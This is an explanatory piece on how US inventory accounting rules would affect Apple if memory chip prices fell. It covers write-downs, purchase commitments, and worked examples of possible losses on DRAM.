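A fall in memory prices would not automatically force Apple to write down its inventory. US accounting rules require a company like Apple to reduce the recorded value of inventory that cost more than its "net realizable value", which is the expected selling price minus the cost of finishing and selling it. Apple mostly sells memory inside devices, so a write-down would depend on whether the finished device still sells for more than it cost.

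Suppose Apple has bought 100 million gigabytes of DRAM at $15 each and the market price falls to $8. If it uses all the chips in iPhones that still earn a good profit, it records no write-down, but its margin is lower because it paid $700 million more than it would have at the new price. If Apple sells fewer phones than planned and has to sell 20 million gigabytes at $8, it loses $7 on each, or $140 million in total. It would have to record that loss as soon as it expected it, even if it hadn't yet sold the chips.

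The same test applies to chips that Apple has promised to buy at a fixed price but not yet received. If Apple cannot cancel the order or recover the cost through its products, it must record the loss before delivery. Apple warns investors of both risks in its annual reports, and says it also sets money aside for cancellation fees when it has ordered too many parts.

Memory makers are much more exposed to write-downs than Apple because they sell the chips themselves. During the 2023 slump, Micron wrote down its inventory by $1.4 billion in a single quarter. Even if half of Apple's $10.4 billion of components were memory and prices fell by 30%, those chips would lose only about $1.6 billion in market value. Apple would still recover most or all of what it paid for them by selling devices.

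How much Apple could lose on its much larger commitments depends on whether they fix the price, the volume or both, which Apple has not disclosed. The dollar total does not show which, because a company can commit to buying a set number of chips and value them at current prices. Apple's DRAM prices are reportedly set each quarter, and its proposed Samsung deal leaves the price open, which suggests that it has mostly secured volume.

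Under contracts of that kind, Apple would pay less within about a quarter if market prices fell, but it could still end up with too many chips. If its devices needed 10% less DRAM than it had agreed to buy in a year, it would have about 320 million spare gigabytes, worth $3.2 billion at $10 per gigabyte. It could store the chips for later models, but would lose money if prices kept falling or the new models needed a different type of chip. A recession, for instance, could easily reduce both phone demand and memory prices, leaving Apple with more spare chips and lowering their value.
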